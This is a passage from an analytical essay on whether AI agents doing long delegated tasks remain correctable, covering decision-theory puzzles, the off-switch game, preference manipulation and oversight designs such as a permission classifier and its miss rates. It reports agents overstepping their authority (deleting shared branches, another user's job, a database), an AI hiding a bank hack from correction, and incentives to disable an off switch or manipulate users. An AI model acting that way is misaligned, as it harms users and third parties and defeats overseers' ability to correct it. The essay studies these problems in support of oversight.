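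Dai gave the example of an AI that is told to make money and hacks into a bank undetected, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence, and would call the AI incorrigible only if it hid the hack to avoid being corrected. This distinction protects his claim about agents that help with their own correction, but even a willing agent's help may be worth little when, as in Dai's example, the user doesn't know there is anything to correct.

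*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a related objection, that developers can fix only the faults they can detect. It gives the example of a shipbuilder who tests a new design on a lake. The tests soon reveal every leak, but they can't show how the hull will behave in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The AI can't solve this problem by reporting its own faults, because it too would be guessing how it will behave in conditions it has never met.

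There is hardly any direct evidence on either side. Wilbin reports that Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, says essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers have tested his idea.

The shipbuilding argument is about extremely capable systems that learn and help redesign themselves over many research projects, so it applies only loosely to an assistant tidying a folder. But longer tasks bring an assistant somewhat closer to those systems. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns. An agent that accepts every correction in sessions that short may respond differently after working alone for a week, when hundreds of its later decisions depend on the one its principal wants to change.

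## What counts as an error when the principal's aims conflict?

A principal can correct a result only if it is wrong by some standard. The manager had such a standard when her assistant archived the budget draft that the accountant still used. The assistant had misread her settled aim, and moving the draft back fixed the mistake.

Her complaint could also come from conflicting aims. Suppose she returns from her week away and thinks the assistant archived too much. She had never decided how to weigh clutter against lost files, so if it had archived half as many files, she might have complained about the clutter instead. She is sincerely unhappy, but the assistant did not misread what she wanted, because she had not decided.

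Her aims can also change because of the assistant's work. She may dislike the new folder structure at first but come to prefer it after using it for two months. The assistant failed by the standard she had when she gave the instruction but succeeded by her current one, which she acquired only by using what it made.

Only the misplaced draft is plainly an error. When aims conflict or change, a principal can accept every step and still reject the result. Two examples from decision theory show that this can happen even to people who make every choice themselves.

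### Paying to go around in a circle

Suppose the person who prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A lives in A and asks an agent to move her whenever it finds a flat she prefers. Each move costs 200 euros, and she thinks each improvement is worth that. The agent offers her C, then B, then A, and she accepts every time. She is then back in A and 600 euros poorer. If this continues, she will have lost 60,000 euros after 300 moves.

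Philosophers call this a money pump. Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed the argument in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). Philosophers usually use it to show that circular preferences are irrational, but it also shows that small losses can add up without limit. Christiano's guarantee that losses grow slowly doesn't apply here, because it assumes a single consistent measure of how good each result is.

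Correction doesn't help her either. She can't say which move was wrong, since she preferred each flat to the one before. If the agent reversed the latest move, she would pay to make it again.

She can do better if she knows which offers are coming. Before accepting B, she can work out that she would then pay to return to A. Accepting B therefore means ending up in A with less money. She prefers C to that, so she stays in C after a single move.

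However, Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a series of offers that catches even people who plan ahead. In terms of the flats, it works like this:

1. She can pay a small fee to stay in A and receive no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can move to B, which also ends the offers.
3. If she refuses that too, she can choose between C and A.

She reasons backward. At the last step she would choose C, since she prefers it to A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So at the first step she is choosing between B and A with a small fee. She prefers A to B by more than the fee, so she pays to keep a flat she already had.

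A person can escape the money pump by making a plan and sticking to it, even when a later offer looks better. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) makes this point about a similar pump, which also depends on an exploiter who keeps making offers.

As in the example, approving each change separately gives the principal no protection in delegated work. But an agent working for her is not normally trying to drain her bank account, so that part of the example doesn't carry over. A circle is also fairly easy to detect, because she ends up with something she had before. An agent that kept a list of the flats she had already left would notice by the third move.

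### The self-torturer

In a harder example, the choices never lead back to the starting point. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a person wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the device has settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each setting raises the current so slightly that he can't tell it from the one below, but the highest settings are excruciating. Once a week he can try and compare all the settings. He then goes back to the setting he was on and decides whether to move up by one. If he does, he receives $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

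At every setting he has a good reason to move up, because he gains $10,000 and feels no different. If he always does so, he will have $10 million after about 19 years and will be in agony. He would then gladly give back all the money to return to setting 0. But he can't find the step where he went wrong, because each one made him richer and felt the same as the one before.

Delegated work can have the same structure. Suppose a manager lets an agent answer one more kind of email each week. Each change saves her ten minutes a week, and her clients hardly notice. After 60 weeks she is saving ten hours a week, but she no longer really knows any of her clients, and she would give up all ten hours to have those relationships back.

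Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, explain such cases through what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. For example, someone writing a good book could skip any particular hour of work and still finish, but a writer who skipped every hour that seemed unnecessary would never write the book.

They argue that a person with a vague project must do enough over the whole period to complete it acceptably, and that the person may work on it at any given moment even if something else looks better then.

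The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. He must stop at a setting that is acceptable for both. He may therefore refuse the next $10,000 at any reasonable setting, although no particular setting is the correct place to stop. If he goes all the way to 1,000, his series of choices is irrational even though no single choice in it is. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality".

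If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a series of choices can go badly wrong even though no single choice in it is an error. That is a difficulty for the defense, which depends on each individual error being small, noticed and reversible.

The philosopher Michael Bratman suggests that the self-torturer should make and keep a plan to stop at, say, setting 25. If he abandons the plan, he can expect to keep going to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he could sensibly stop at 26 instead, with more money and an acceptable amount of pain. People who browse the web before writing an important memo usually stop in time to finish it, without deciding in advance exactly when to stop.

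### Whether each step is really harmless

Some philosophers think the self-torturer does make ordinary mistakes. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy in which the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time, and otherwise call them "moderately painful". This difference is evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more. At some point the extra pain is no longer worth $10,000, and every later step is a mistake. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) similarly argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague.

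On this view, the self-torturer has a consistent standard but does not notice when he breaks it. The defense would then fail for a more familiar reason, because it requires the principal to notice errors.

Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with the example of a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each choice is exactly like the last, so smoking never stops being worthwhile at any particular cigarette. Standard decision theory then allows the smoker to accept every cigarette or none, but smoking a few and then quitting seems reasonable.

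Their reply is fairly convincing for risks that repeat, such as an agent skipping a routine backup each evening. For the manager's emails, the graded view seems at least as plausible, since each handover probably weakens a relationship slightly. But on both views, if she compares each week only with the week before, she may never see a reason to stop.

Other features of the puzzle fit delegation less well. Unlike the self-torturer, who can never go back, the manager can start answering her own emails again, though some clients may already have left. Many delegated tasks also end before the small changes add up to much, so the puzzle matters more for standing instructions than for a single job.

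The manager is worse off than the self-torturer in one respect, because the self-torturer knows from the start which offers are coming and where they lead. Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier steps and doesn't expect any more. He seems entirely rational at each step, even though he ends up in agony. A principal who sees one proposed change at a time, without its history, is in much the same position.

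### When changing course causes the loss

Conflicting aims can cause losses even without a long series of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach vacation with her children and a two-month painting course. She doesn't think either is better. They aren't equally good either, because then a tiny improvement to one would make her prefer it, and adding a seventh day at the beach doesn't make her prefer the vacation. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

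Suppose Kay asks an agent to choose between the painting course and the beach, and it pays a deposit on the course. A week later she tells it to book the beach instead. Because she loses the deposit, she can pay for only six days there rather than seven. The agent was entitled to book the course and Kay was entitled to change her mind, but the two choices together lost her a day.

The defense treats correction as the way to repair a mistake, but here Kay's correction caused the loss. Bratman's advice to stick with a plan would have prevented it. But an agent that followed this advice too strictly would resist its principal's instructions, and the defense depends on the agent accepting them.

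### The case for small steps

Defenders can reply that people live with conflicting aims all the time and mostly manage well. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments do too. In *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), he imagines an official who must set inflation policy. The official could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. He could then compare every possible policy, even abolishing markets.

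Nobody has the time or knowledge to do this. A more realistic official would set a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, adjust it for a few others, and compare a small number of familiar policies. He would not try to rank even the few values he was considering.

Lindblom called the full method "root" and the realistic one "branch". According to the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, officials using the root method settle values before they compare policies, while those using the branch method choose values and policies together. An official who can't say how much unemployment he would accept for stable prices may still clearly prefer one of two slightly different budgets. People who disagree about values can also agree on a policy, and Lindblom took such agreement as the practical test of a good policy.

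According to *Assessing incrementalism*, he answered the worry that small comparisons leave important things out by arguing that every important value or interest has a "watchdog", someone who will object when a policy neglects it. Governments also make and remake policy endlessly, so whatever they overlook in one decision can come up in the next.

The philosopher Karl Popper defended gradual reform for a related reason. According to the encyclopedia entry *piecemeal social engineering*, he expected grand plans for society to fail because nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, which strongly influences history. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he recommends small adjustments and "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". A reformer who changes one thing at a time can see what went wrong and change it back.

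This is a good answer to the claim that an agent can't serve someone with inconsistent aims. The manager only has to say whether the folder is better than it was, which she can do repeatedly without deciding how much clutter is worth tolerating to avoid losing a file. If she moves too far in one direction, somebody complains. The money pump and the self-torturer both depend on a person who keeps accepting offers without acting on where they lead, and most people eventually stop accepting them.

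The sociologist Amitai Etzioni was less optimistic. In a 1967 article, he objected that small steps can lead back to where they started, or go in several directions and get nowhere. The person moving between flats is a literal example. He also thought that incrementalism neglects the few fundamental decisions that set the direction for the small ones, and underrepresents people too weak or badly organized to defend their interests. He proposed combining detailed comparisons of nearby options with an occasional, rougher look at the whole field, an approach he called mixed scanning.

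His objection applies well to the manager's emails. She made sixty small decisions about which messages to hand over but never considered whether she wanted to deal with clients at all.

### When the agent makes the comparisons

Lindblom's official compares the options himself, so the argument for small steps is somewhat weaker when an agent compares them for its principal during a long task.

One reason is that Lindblom's official works out what he values by choosing. If the manager had to pick between two versions of the archive, she would learn how much clutter bothers her. When the assistant picks for her, she doesn't learn this, so her aims are no clearer after a hundred decisions than after one.

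The watchdogs may also be missing. The accountant would have defended her spreadsheets if she had heard about the plan on Monday, but nobody told her. A government usually takes weeks or months to make a change, which gives people time to object, but an agent can make hundreds of changes overnight.

The bookkeeping agent followed Popper's advice to compare what it expected with what it achieved, but the two kept matching because both relied on the same faulty definition. The comparison works much better when the expectations are those of someone who knows what the work was for.

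The manager may then find the assistant's choices hard to judge. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)* describes Lindblom's point that an official knows the past steps behind a policy and outsiders do not, so each may find the other's reasoning puzzling even when both are sensible. By Friday, the assistant's decisions depend on four days of choices the manager has never seen. She may object to a decision that was reasonable in context, or approve one only because the summary leaves out the choice that mattered.

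The defense still works despite these problems when many outcomes would be acceptable and the agent is likely to stay among them. This fits Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, in which there is a range of acceptable places to stop and no best one. A human assistant left alone with the folder for a week would also have to balance clutter against lost files, and Christiano asks only that an AI do no worse. The defense is much weaker when the agent can leave the acceptable range before anyone checks its work.

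There may also be a standard for judging the agent's conduct when there is none for judging the result. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that it is unclear what aligning an AI with a person means once the person's preferences change or conflict. They would judge an AI by norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and they think the people the AI affects should negotiate and agree on those norms.

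Under such norms, an assistant that noticed the conflict between avoiding clutter and avoiding lost files and hid it from the manager would have made a mistake, however she felt about the folder, so she would have something definite to correct. But two assistants could both follow the norms and leave her with very different folders, and she couldn't use the norms to choose between them.

### Why an uncertain agent would ask

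An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can ask before acting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show when this is worthwhile. In their game, an agent is considering an action worth U to a human, and only the human knows U. The agent can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

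Suppose the manager's assistant is considering merging two sets of spreadsheets. It thinks there is a 60% chance the merge would be worth 10 to her and a 40% chance it would be worth −10.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she always allows good merges and stops bad ones.

The assistant therefore expects to gain 4 by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent that wants what is best for a rational human never loses by waiting for that human's decision. It gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

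The gain shrinks if the manager sometimes decides wrongly. The table assumes that she is equally likely to decide correctly on good and bad merges.

| Chance that she decides correctly | Value of asking | Gain compared with acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |

In this example, the gain from asking is 10 × (q − p), where q is the chance that she decides correctly and p is the assistant's confidence that the merge is good (at least 50%). The assistant should ask only if she is more reliable than its own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, but they also find that the incentive to defer falls as people become less reliable. In their extreme case, a car driving a toddler alone to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.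 *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also points out that the agent can't always trust the human to be rational.

The formula suggests a problem for long tasks. Suppose the bookkeeping agent is 60% confident in its definition on the first day and its principal is right 90% of the time. It expects to gain 3 by asking. By the fifth day, a successful prediction test and a randomized experiment have raised its confidence to 95%, although the definition is still wrong. It now expects to lose 0.5 by asking, so it goes ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

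The paper analyzes a single decision and leaves sequences of decisions to future work. It also assumes that the human's choice is the agent's only source of information about U. If the agent had another source, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

The more basic limitation is that U must exist. The person moving between flats answers every question according to her preferences, so an agent that asks before each move still leads her back to the flat she started in. Asking protects her from an agent that misreads her preferences, but here the preferences themselves cause the problem.

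Conflicting aims can even give such an agent a reason to stop asking. Suppose the manager approves archiving old drafts on Monday because she is thinking about clutter, and objects to it on Thursday because she is thinking about lost files. An agent that assumes there is one true value behind both answers will conclude that she got one of them wrong. If this happens often, the agent will treat her inconsistency, which the defense is meant to tolerate, as evidence that her judgment is little better than chance, and the last row of the table will apply.

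### Aims that the work changes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when an AI's actions change what a person wants. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who would rather never see them. The first time it does, he rates the experience at −100. But he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one at 100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his original views.

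Suppose the system maximizes the ratings Bob gives at the time, and doing nothing scores zero. Showing him conspiracy theories for ten rounds scores −100 in the first round and 100 in each of the other nine, for a total of 800. The system will therefore convert him, and he will be satisfied with the result.

Using Bob's original preferences avoids this but can cause the opposite problem. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, because stopping would score badly by the preferences it learned. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them at the start, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

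They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count and find flaws in all of them. Some rules reward influence that people would probably object to, while others are so cautious that the AI may do nothing in many situations.

The ratings alone don't determine whether a change is acceptable. With the same ratings, Bob might dislike opera only until he has heard a lot of it, and many people would then welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right standard sometimes depends on facts about the situation that the mathematics leaves out.

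They also find that the period over which a system adds up its rewards matters. Under mild conditions, a system that maximizes a person's ratings as she gives them will always have an incentive to influence her if the period is long enough. Shortening the period removes some of these incentives but can create others. This period is different from the number of dependent decisions in a task, but an agent rewarded for its principal's satisfaction over months of work has more to gain by changing what satisfies her than one rewarded for each reply.

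An agent can also change its principal's aims without any incentive to do so. Suppose the manager of the bookkeeping company reads the agent's report on 7,000 "lost" customers and decides that she does want people to log in more often. The faulty definition now matches her aim, and she is satisfied, but her satisfaction doesn't show whether she had a good reason to change her mind. If she learned something true from the report, such as that inactive customers tend to cancel later, she would probably have welcomed the change on the first day. If only the agent's circular evidence persuaded her, she has adopted its mistake as her goal.

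This weakens a test the defense relies on. If a principal stops objecting over a long task, the agent may have learned what she wants, or she may have adapted to what it does. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whether the earlier or later self's preferences should count. A friend who does this well usually knows what the other person was like before. The manager's assistant could keep a copy of the old folder, but when she opened it two months later, she would judge it by her preferences at that time.

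## Can better design keep long tasks correctable?

An agent's designers can limit what it does before the manager has had a say and make more of its work reversible, though they can't decide for her how much clutter to accept to avoid losing a file.

### Permission at the point of action

An agent can ask for permission before each action that might do damage, so the principal can stop harmful ones. This supports the premise that each misreading does little damage. Because users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, Anthropic built an "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides in the user's place.

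Auto mode checks actions according to the harm they could do. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and the user has to decide.

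The classifier treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user agrees to it. Two cases adapted from Anthropic's incident log show how this applies when an agent fills gaps in its instructions. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that fitted a pattern, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In the other, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode is designed to block both deletions.

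The classifier first runs a quick check, which is instructed to block when in doubt, and then a slower check that reviews whatever the quick one flagged. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorized.

| Checks used | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
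|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check makes the system much less annoying but stops fewer dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Misses also add up over a long task. If an agent attempted four overeager actions and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.83^4, or about 53%.

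In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), which doesn't mention overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. The classifier has to interpret what the user meant, just as the agent does, so it can misread the same vague sentence.

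Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission prompts, but arguably a step backward for those who read every prompt carefully. It gives no figure for how many dangerous actions a typical user, who approves nearly everything, would have caught.

Permission systems also check actions rather than interpretations. When the bookkeeping agent decided to count customers as lost after 30 days without a login, it only had to read data, which needs no approval. A classifier might have stopped the offers to customers, but by then the analysis and the prediction model already depended on the faulty definition.

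### Revising the request while the agent works

A principal who sees a task going wrong usually has to either let it finish or stop it and start over. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose an agent that shows its progress continuously and accepts changes to the request at any time. This would reduce the work needed to correct a mistake and let the principal correct it before much else depends on it.

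When the request changes, Zhai and colleagues' agent finds the first action that conflicts with the new version and that it cannot exactly undo. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for what it has done since, and makes a new plan. Going back less far would leave the conflicting action in place, while going back further would throw away more good work. Zhai and colleagues prove that this rule is best, assuming that repairs take more effort and more work is discarded the further back the agent goes.

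In one run, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after nine steps. The agent kept eight of them and compensated for the ninth. An agent that restarted from scratch discarded all nine and ran out of steps before finishing.

They tested the rule with DeepSeek-V3 on three kinds of task: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. The tools were simulated. Each revision contradicted something the agent had already done and could only compensate for. Another AI scored the results from 1 to 5, and the table shows each method's averages over 144 runs.

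| Response to the revision | Score | Earlier actions discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, because the agent knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |
| Start again | 3.17 | 11.4 | 117,000 |
| Return to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 | 137,000 |
| Follow the new request but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Returning to the first conflict worked about as well as starting again, and the agent discarded far fewer actions. It had to reverse or compensate for fewer than one action per run, compared with 3.4 for a restart, which matters when each reversal means another message to a guest or a hotel. However, returning to the conflict used more tokens than a restart.

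The rule works better when a principal changes her mind than when the agent misread her. Suppose the manager of the bookkeeping company writes on the fifth day that "leaving" means canceling a subscription. Sending the offers is the first action that conflicts with this correction and that the agent can't exactly undo, so the rule returns the agent to just before that step. Its notes still contain the 7,000 "lost" customers and the theory about tax deadlines. The agent might realize that both are wrong while making its new plan, but the rule doesn't require it to check. To remove errors that came from its original guess, the agent has to go back to that guess, which requires knowing which guess it was.

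### Saying what must stay the same

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that operates ordinary applications through the screen and also lets the user list facts that the agent must leave alone. For each item in a task, TaskVM displays what the user wants, what must not change and what is currently on the screen. Someone who postpones a briefing by a day could ask for a new calendar entry and a new announcement while protecting a flight booking. A separate verifier then examines fresh screenshots, so the agent can't finish a task just by reporting success. This should help the user notice mistakes that a summary would leave out.

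On a benchmark of 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21. The same AI model met them all in 18 when it worked directly and in 17 when it made a plan first. A difference of three or four tasks could easily be chance, and TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent.

Yang and colleagues also asked 37 people to supervise recorded runs, once through TaskVM and once through a chat window. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used TaskVM's rollback, while two reset the agent through chat. However, the same number of scored corrections, 18 of 35, had produced the right result by the end of the task with each interface.

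The study was designed to compare how people experience the two interfaces, so equal success doesn't show that TaskVM is useless. But higher trust without better corrections is a mixed result for the defense, because people who trust an agent more may check it less. Participants correctly answered 85% of questions about the state of the applications with TaskVM, compared with 73% with the other interface, though only eight people answered them with both interfaces.

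A list of protected facts can have the same gaps as an instruction. If the project manager forgot that the accountant used the budget draft, she would leave it off the list, and the verifier would still confirm that every listed file was safe. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to protect itself takes effort. Every part of TaskVM, including the verifier, also ran on the same model, so the agent and the verifier could misunderstand the task in the same way.

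### Asking before other work depends on the answer

In the test by Zhai and colleagues, the agent that knew the final request from the start scored higher than any that had to adapt, and it used just over half as many tokens as the one that went back to the first conflict. An agent can get some of this benefit by asking about a gap in the request before it builds on a guess.

A simple calculation shows which questions are worth the interruption. Suppose a question takes the principal c minutes, the agent's guess has probability p of being wrong, and d later decisions would rest on it, each taking r minutes to redo. The agent should ask if

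p × d × r > c.

Suppose a question takes five minutes to answer, the agent's guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, and each decision based on it takes a minute to redo. Asking then saves time on average when more than 25 decisions depend on the answer. The bookkeeping agent should therefore ask what "leaving" means but not what to call a chart, even if it is equally unsure about both. A busy principal would get a few important questions at the start instead of a steady stream.

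OpenAI (2025) gave similar advice in an earlier version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It asked the assistant to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask questions where appropriate.

The calculation works only for gaps the agent notices, and the AM-Bench estimates suggest that even perfect answers recover little when agents don't realize that a limit is missing. The agent also has to predict how much will depend on each answer, which is difficult at the start of a long task, when it hasn't yet discovered most of the work.

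### Keeping a record of assumptions

When an agent goes ahead without asking, it can write down its assumptions and which later work relies on them. The bookkeeping agent's record might have read: "Counted customers as lost after 30 days without a login. The analysis, the prediction model and the offers all use this." The manager could have found the mistake in seconds without reading the analysis. The agent could have used the record to find everything it needed to redo. The rule of returning to the first conflict doesn't guarantee that the agent will find all of this work.

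Such a record is useful only if it stays short enough to read. Suppose the folder assistant makes 200 gap-filling decisions in a week and each entry takes 15 seconds to read. The manager would need 50 minutes to read the whole list. If the assistant sorted its assumptions by how much work depends on each, she could read the top ten in two and a half minutes.

The evidence for this measure is indirect. The AgentHabit study found that models said they would flag their assumptions much more often than they actually flagged them. A short list of assumptions doesn't show that the agent made few guesses, because an agent that treats a guess as a fact has no reason to list it.

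### Reversible choices and delayed commitments

No planning method can unsend an email, so Zhai and colleagues argue that some drawbacks of changing course can be reduced only with different tools or workflows. They recommend making actions reversible by default and leaving irreversible steps until late in the task.

The folder assistant could have moved suspected duplicates to a holding area and deleted nothing until the manager came back. The drive was almost full, so she would have had to pay for more storage. Reversible options often cost more. If a hotel charges 180 euros for a room that can't be canceled and 200 for one with a full refund, the refundable room costs less on average when the booking has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. An agent that doesn't know the dates should pay the extra 20 euros or ask.

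This measure also helps people who haven't made up their minds. Kay lost a day of her beach vacation because her agent had paid a deposit on the painting course. If the deposit had been refundable, she could have changed her mind and lost nothing, but the agent would still have had no basis for choosing between the course and the beach.

Waiting can create other problems. If the assistant reorganized a private copy of the folder, nobody would lose anything during the week, but it would then have to merge the copy with five days of her colleagues' work. The assistant may also save up so many irreversible steps that the principal approves them all at once without reading them.

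### Stronger review for actions that are harder to repair

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that the less able an organization is to repair the result of an action, the more evidence and independent review it should require beforehand. Low-risk actions can go ahead in batches. A check after a payment or a message "records consent too late". The check should also show exactly what is about to happen. Before an agent buys a flight, for example, the customer should see the itinerary, final price, travelers and restrictions, because "shall I proceed?" alone gives them nothing to judge.

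Requiring approval for irreversible actions would take little of the principal's time if such actions are rare. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, so at that rate a task with 1,000 calls would need about eight approvals. Requiring approval would also address losses that rework can't reverse, which the square-root rule for check-ins leaves out.

The agent shouldn't be the only judge of which actions are irreversible. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. A safer system would label each tool by whether its actions can be reversed, and require approval for any tool without a label. This kind of review would still protect the principal mainly from large losses. For example, the manager could refuse every deletion and still return to find forty thousand files sorted on a mistaken assumption.

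Shi and DiFranzo would make permissions cover people as well as files. Access to a shared calendar, for example, doesn't give an agent authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. They also want anyone affected by an agent's action to be able to identify it, challenge it and get it corrected. The accountant could then have acted as one of Lindblom's "watchdogs" and objected on Tuesday, while the manager was still away. But this measure requires attention from people who never chose to delegate anything.

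To see how well developers and researchers describe these protections, Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers.

| Feature | Documents that describe it clearly |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Checks placed before consequential actions | 6 |
| Checking independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
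| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

One person did the main coding. The systems may also have protections that the documents don't mention, so the count shows only what the public can find out about how they work. Shi and DiFranzo didn't test whether matching review to reversibility prevents harm.

### Penalties for side effects

An older idea was to build caution into the agent's objective. In the second half of the 2010s, AI safety researchers proposed penalizing an agent for changes that its task didn't require. The agent would then prefer plans that left the rest of the world alone, even if nobody had listed what to protect. This would limit the harm from misread instructions without requiring the principal's attention during the task.

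The content recommender from the section on check-ins shows both the appeal and the difficulty. It maximized revenue and quality while neglecting diversity and well-being. Suppose its designers subtract λ (lambda) points for every point of diversity or well-being it destroys. The table shows where the system would then settle, with the same starting scores and limit as before.

| Penalty weight (λ) | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total the designers value |
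|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 7 | 16 |

With a weight of seven or more, the system changes nothing. Any weight between one seventh and seven leaves the designers better off than at the start, so in this example they can get the weight wrong by a large factor and still benefit.

But the penalty works here because the system can measure diversity and well-being, and the designers left those out partly because well-being was hard to measure. A general penalty would have to count every kind of change. If it counted files moved, the folder assistant would lose points for doing what the manager asked. The best weight for the penalty also depends on how much the principal cares about side effects compared with the task. The recommender's designers value all four scores equally, so their best weight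 is 1, but there is no right weight for the project manager because she has never decided how much she cares about side effects.

### Written guidance for models

Developers now pursue the same aim through written guidance. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents with incomplete instructions to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". This guidance lets agents guess but is meant to limit the effects of a wrong guess.

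OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from OpenAI, says models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that the revision also changed the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. Communication matters to the defense because a principal can't correct a side effect they don't know about.

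Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior the company intends for Claude. Anthropic uses it in training and says it directly shapes how Claude behaves.

Guidance takes none of the principal's time during a task. But it describes what developers want and doesn't show how often their models do it. It may also help least where the choice is hardest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An assistant faces a difficult case when it decides how many old files to archive for someone who wants neither clutter nor losses.

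### The attention these measures take back

People delegate work partly to stop thinking about it, and most of these measures require them to think about it again. Suppose the project manager spends 10 minutes answering questions on Monday, 15 minutes listing files to protect, five minutes each day from Monday to Friday reading the AI's assumptions, and 10 minutes approving deletions when she returns. If tidying the folder herself would have taken 20 hours, this hour of supervision still saves her 19. If it would have taken 90 minutes, she saves only 30 minutes and has to interrupt her holiday five times.

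The measures are therefore easiest to justify on long tasks, where they matter most to the defense. They also work best when the manager knows what she wants. Suppose the assistant asks whether she would rather keep too much or risk archiving something that people still use. She tells it to clear out the clutter but not lose anything important, which leaves the question unanswered. It chooses a cutoff of one year and records the choice. The archive is reversible, so she can change the cutoff to two years and back again, but when she reads the entry the next day, she can't say whether one year is wrong.
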